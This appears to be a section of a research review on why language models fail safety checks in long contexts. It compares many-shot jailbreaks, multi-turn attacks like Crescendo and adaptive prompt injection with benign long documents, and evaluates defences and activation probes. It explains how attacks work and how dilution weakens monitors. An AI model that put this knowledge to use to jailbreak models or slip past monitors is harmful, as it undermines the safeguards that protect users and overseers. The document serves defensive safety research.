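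Automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who had run only the search would have underestimated the share of those cases in which an attack could succeed by 31 percentage points.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points.

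Neither study focused on long contexts, and the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study had no fixed limit on computing power. Their results show what a determined attacker can do, but not how much computing an attack requires. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured both, and found that models with similar attack success rates can require different amounts of computing to break. Because every attempt in a long context uses a lot of computing, attack success rates for long contexts should be reported with the number of attempts, their length, and what the attacker knew about the system.

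Well-chosen attacks can also provide the same strength of evidence with fewer trials than benign testing. In an illustrative calculation by Kaur, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A passive test would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful outcome to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both models, its failure is no evidence that the model is safe. Testers should therefore prefer attacks that distinguish safer models from less safe ones, even if other attacks succeed more often.

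### Newer models that are better at both

If models with low benign failure rates also resisted attacks better, testers could use the benign rate as an easier substitute for attack tests. A correlation across models is weak evidence that it would work when the models differ in age. Developers tend to improve many things at once, so newer models may do better on both tests for unrelated reasons. The table gives invented figures for six models.

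| Model | Year | Benign failure rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 12% | 80% |
| B | 2024 | 10% | 90% |
| C | 2025 | 5% | 50% |
| D | 2025 | 4% | 60% |
| E | 2026 | 1% | 20% |
| F | 2026 | 0.5% | 30% |

Across all six models, the rank correlation between the two rates is 0.83, but within each year the model with the lower benign failure rate is easier to attack. A developer choosing between the two newest models on their benign results would therefore pick the more vulnerable one. The close agreement that Fu and colleagues found among 15 models may partly reflect differences between generations of models.

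Williams and colleagues provide a more relevant comparison because they followed successive versions of one model series. They tried to predict whether each type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in ordinary use. For types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions based on prompts that had previously made models misbehave had the correct direction 54% of the time, which is close to chance. For the same types, predictions based on the simulation with ordinary conversations were correct 92% of the time. Scores on deliberately difficult prompts were therefore a poor guide to changes in ordinary use, even within one series, although the prompts were a fixed set rather than an adaptive attack and the comparison covered only a few types of disallowed content.

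Researchers could reduce the influence of a model's age by comparing models from the same period, or by controlling for release date and general ability. It would be better evidence to train one copy of a model to fail less often after natural long contexts, and compare it with an otherwise identical copy without that training. If attacks then succeed less often on the trained copy but just as often on the other, the two kinds of failure probably share a cause.

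## Whether a defence against one kind of length covers the other

Several research groups have trained models or added safeguards to prevent failures in long contexts. If failures in benign and adversarial contexts have the same cause, a defence against one kind should also help with the other. But a defence that makes a model refuse more requests of every kind will lower both failure rates whatever their causes, so testers also need to check that the model still answers harmless requests. A defence may also only teach a model to recognise one attack's format. If so, the defence's failure to help elsewhere is little evidence about causes.

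The experiments so far suggest that safety failures in long contexts have at least two causes, dilution by neutral text and demonstrations of compliance. If these causes are separate, a defence against one should do little against the other.

### Training on staged dialogues

Meta tested both kinds of length for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning them on safe answers that follow demonstrations of unsafe ones. According to Meta, this effectively neutralised many-shot attacks, even with 256 shots, and had little or no effect on false refusals.

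Meta then ran two long-context tests. In the first, DocQA, the model received a long document with information that someone could misuse, followed by related questions. This is a hard test of benign length, because documents that contained the answer weakened safety most in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. In the second, Many-shot, Meta filled a chat history with unsafe requests and answers and ended with an unrelated request.

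In both tests, the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, broke Meta's safety policy less often than two unnamed competitors, although it refused more harmless requests than one of them. These results don't show whether training on staged dialogues also helped with documents, because Meta doesn't report a DocQA result for an otherwise identical model without that training. The Many-shot test has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything after an unsafe dialogue would get a perfect score.

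The training may give only narrow protection, since in tests by Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B resisted attacks that used harmful question-and-answer pairs as filler better than those that used essays. Both fillers were tested only as part of an attack, so the comparison does not show how the training affected refusals in benign contexts.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama 3.1 8B further on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate answer, ordinary conversations, and number-sequence tasks. Anthropic had found that training hardly changed how quickly additional shots made harmful answers more probable, but here it made a large difference. On three of the four test sets, additional shots no longer made the harmful answer more probable, up to the maximum of 48 shots. On the fourth, the probability still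 rose, but more slowly. The researchers estimate that the attack would begin to work there at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, though their tests stayed within 8,192 tokens.

They also tested a second defence, which removes the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's from any user input. An attacker then has to imitate the markers, which makes a staged dialogue look less like a real conversation. This defence alone stopped the attack on three of the four sets. It would not help a model that fails after documents or build logs, since these normally contain no such markers.

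A defence could also stop many-shot attacks by making a model worse at learning from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery checked for this with a harmless task, in which the model had to infer from examples that it should label digits as odd or even. The trained model could still do this. They did not test harmful requests after long documents, so their results do not show whether the training also works when the long context is benign.

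Huang and colleagues trained models on a broader mix of eight tasks. Five paired harmless long contexts with harmful or misleading questions, two used partly harmful contexts, and one used a fully harmful context. The models also became safer on test tasks they had not been trained on. This shows some transfer between long-context tasks, but not which training tasks caused it. Training a model only on the five tasks with harmless contexts, then testing it on staged dialogues, would be more informative.

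### One refusal at the end of the context

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that needs no training. After the user's request, the system adds one fixed exchange in which an assistant refuses a different harmful question. The table gives attack success rates for contexts with 32 to 256 shots.

| Model | Highest rate without the defence | Rate with the defence |
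|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5%, at 64 shots | Up to 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5%, at 256 shots | Up to 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1%, at 256 shots | Up to 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7%, at 256 shots | Up to 2.1% |

The defence did not weaken as the number of shots increased. Its benefit at 32 shots is less certain, because the paper gives two figures for undefended Qwen at that length, 22.0% in one test and 39.5% in another.

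In Llama, the attack succeeded less often the later the refusal appeared in the context. The success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. An older defence that adds ten safe examples to the prompt only reduced the rate to 55.0%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary form of harmful training. In their account, each demonstration changes the model's activations at the final request in roughly the way that a small training step on that example would. The added refusal pushes them back:

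total shift ≈ shift from harmful demonstrations + shift from the refusal

They did find that, as the number of shots rose from 1 to 16, the activations for a fixed harmful request moved steadily towards those for harmless requests. But the formula is a sum, which is the same in any order, so it does not explain why the refusal has to come last. The simple Bayesian account has the same problem, and it also predicts that one refusal would cancel only a few shots. A simpler explanation is that models give extra weight to the most recent text.

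If so, the defence might also help in benign long contexts, where the refusal would still be the last thing the model reads. Repeating the request at the end modestly helped the tool-using models that Takehi and colleagues studied. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues used long documents only to check that the model remained useful, and Llama's scores on two long-document benchmarks fell by 0.4 and 0.2 points. Adding harmful requests to those documents would have tested whether the defence works in benign long contexts.

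The defence also had little effect on refusals of short harmless prompts. Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% in one test, and the largest increase was from 1.6% to 3.2%, for Qwen in another. The researchers did not measure such refusals in long contexts. Even their attack prompts averaged only about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the model, so the results are little evidence of how the defence would work in contexts of 100,000 tokens.

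The defence reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all four models in the main comparison, against two kinds of escalating conversation. GPT-4o's rate had been 100% in one of these tests. Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed, so the added exchange probably did not distract the model from the user's request. Still, such uniform results need a test with attackers who know about the defence, especially since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied by adapting their attacks.

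### A safety instruction followed by a long book

Developers often put safety instructions at the start of the context, where later text can separate them from the request. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested whether such instructions still work when the request comes much later. They put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between a safety instruction and a harmful request, and compared the instruction with defences that change the model's internal processing. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

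The filler was benign, since the researchers had no reason to expect a history of horses to weaken refusal. However, they put each request inside one of two short jailbreak templates. The experiment therefore shows whether ordinary text can make an existing attack stronger, but not how often the model refuses plain requests after a long book. The table gives the attack success rate without any defence.

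| Tokens of filler | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% |
| 8,192 | 47.5% |
| 16,384 | 49.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.1% |
| 65,536 | 64.1% |

The filler first made the attack weaker, then stronger. It may affect other attacks more. Lowet and Kurzeja used only these templates because padding considerably changed the success of their other attacks even in the undefended model, which would have made the defences hard to compare. The choice was reasonable for that purpose, but it left out the cases where benign length mattered most.

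The safety instruction became less effective as the filler grew, and eventually the model did worse with it than without it. The researchers suggest that the model pays less attention to a distant instruction. This could explain why the instruction stopped helping, but not why it made the model do worse.

Two other defences, refusal steering and the constitutional adapter, act on every token and remained effective at all the lengths tested. Refusal steering adds the refusal direction to the model's activations. The constitutional adapter is a small add-on trained on synthetic conversations and stories in which an AI follows the principles that Anthropic has published for its Claude models. The researchers subtract from it a similar add-on trained on material without those principles, to remove the general effects of training on synthetic text.

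They also tested these defences against repeated attempts and escalating conversations. The table gives attack success rates calculated from the improvements they reported. The adapter figures are averages over three training runs of the version that changes the model's weights.

| Defence | Best of 75 random variations | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
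| Safety instruction | 15.6% | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| Refusal steering | 24.3% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Constitutional adapter | 13.0% | 75.3% | 58.8% |

Crescendo and ActorAttack use a language model that adapts its messages over several turns. Refusal steering worked despite the long book and greatly reduced the success of random variations, but these adaptive attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. This is the clearest evidence so far that a defence can work in long benign contexts without stopping long adversarial ones.

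The table exaggerates the difference, because a large change in each attempt's chance of success can have little effect on an overall rate near 100%. Crescendo could make up to 20 queries per request. If these were independent and equally likely to succeed, a fall from 99.2% to 90.9% would mean that the chance per query fell from about 21% to 11%. By the same calculation, the chance per attempt in the best-of-75 test fell from about 1.9% to 0.4%. Refusal steering thus seems to have roughly halved the success rate of each query in the conversations, but cut that of each random variation to about a fifth. Queries in a conversation are not independent, so this comparison is rough.

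The adapter gave better results but made the model less capable. The share of programming tasks that the model completed correctly fell from 45.8% to about 25%, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about 4 points. Some of the reduction in attack success could therefore come from the model being less competent or too cautious in general. Effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test many-shot jailbreaking or long filler chosen by an attacker, so even the adapter's results cover only some of the ways an attacker can use length.

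### Monitors that resist dilution

Developers can also monitor inputs with a separate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones.

Some earlier probes average a score over all tokens, which makes them vulnerable to dilution. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and every other token scores 0. The average is 0.37 with 250 tokens of filler and 0.003 with 32,000. One of the new designs instead uses the highest-scoring token in each of several parallel components:

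probe score = sum over components of the highest token score

In the example, each component's highest score stays at 5 no matter how much neutral text surrounds the request. But each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm.

The new probe designs worked better on long inputs, but the researchers' methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Here too, fixing dilution seems to leave another weakness. The evidence is incomplete because the existing jailbreaks and automated attacks used only short contexts, so Kramár and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for an effective long context. A probe only detects harmful requests, so these results do not show how often Gemini itself would refuse them.

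Chen, Wu and Hu tested several remedies for guardrails in *LongGuard*, and one of them, splitting the input, helped with both neutral filler and many-shot attacks. The two problems may still have different causes in a chat model. A many-shot attack gives a guardrail many harmful passages to detect, while a chat model has to resist imitating them.

### An experiment that crosses the two kinds of length

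To find out whether the causes are shared, researchers could make three versions of one open model. They would leave the first unchanged, train the second to refuse harmful requests after ordinary long documents, and train the third to refuse them after staged dialogues. Both training sets should use the same requests and have the same total length. The researchers would then test all three versions on a separate set of requests in every combination of the conditions below.

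| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Context length | 1,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 100,000 tokens |
| Filler | Unrelated logs, documents on the request's subject, harmless questions and answers, staged compliance |
| Position of the request | Before, in the middle of, or after the filler |
| Attacker search | None, or the most effective of 100 contexts |

The researchers would either draw each context at random from its source or search the source for the context that produced the most harmful answers. Searching ordinary logs as well as staged dialogues would separate the effect of the content from the effect of selecting it, which existing comparisons usually mix. The researchers should search with one set of requests and measure success with another, because the best of 100 contexts will have done well partly by luck. They should also repeat the search for each version of the model, or they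 would measure only whether training stops attacks that worked on the original.

Every condition also needs matched harmless tasks, to distinguish refusal from inability and to reveal needless refusals. These tasks should include staged dialogues followed by harmless requests, which Meta's Many-shot test lacked, and a task the model must learn from examples, like the one Ackerman and Panickssery used.

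About 200 harmful requests per condition, each with its own context, would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%. With 96 conditions and an equal number of harmless tasks, each version of the model would need 38,400 trials and about 1.4 billion input tokens, not counting the search. A smaller first experiment could use only documents and staged dialogues of 32,000 tokens, with the request always at the end and no search. Testing all three versions this way would take 2,400 trials and about 77 million tokens.

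The researchers should compare changes in the odds of failure as well as percentage points, because the two kinds of context may start from very different failure rates. Suppose training on documents reduces the failure rate from 20% to 10% after documents and from 60% to 50% after staged dialogues. Both rates fall by 10 points, but the odds fall by a factor of 2.25 after documents and 1.5 after dialogues.

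If each kind of training helped only with its own kind of context, the causes would probably be separate. The researchers should first test the third version on staged dialogues in an unfamiliar format, in case it had only learned to recognise its training examples. If training on documents also protected against staged dialogues without increasing refusals of harmless requests, a shared cause would be more likely. The training might also lower the average failure rate after ordinary documents while a new search still finds documents that reliably make the model comply. The model would then be safer in ordinary use but still vulnerable to an attacker who can choose the documents.
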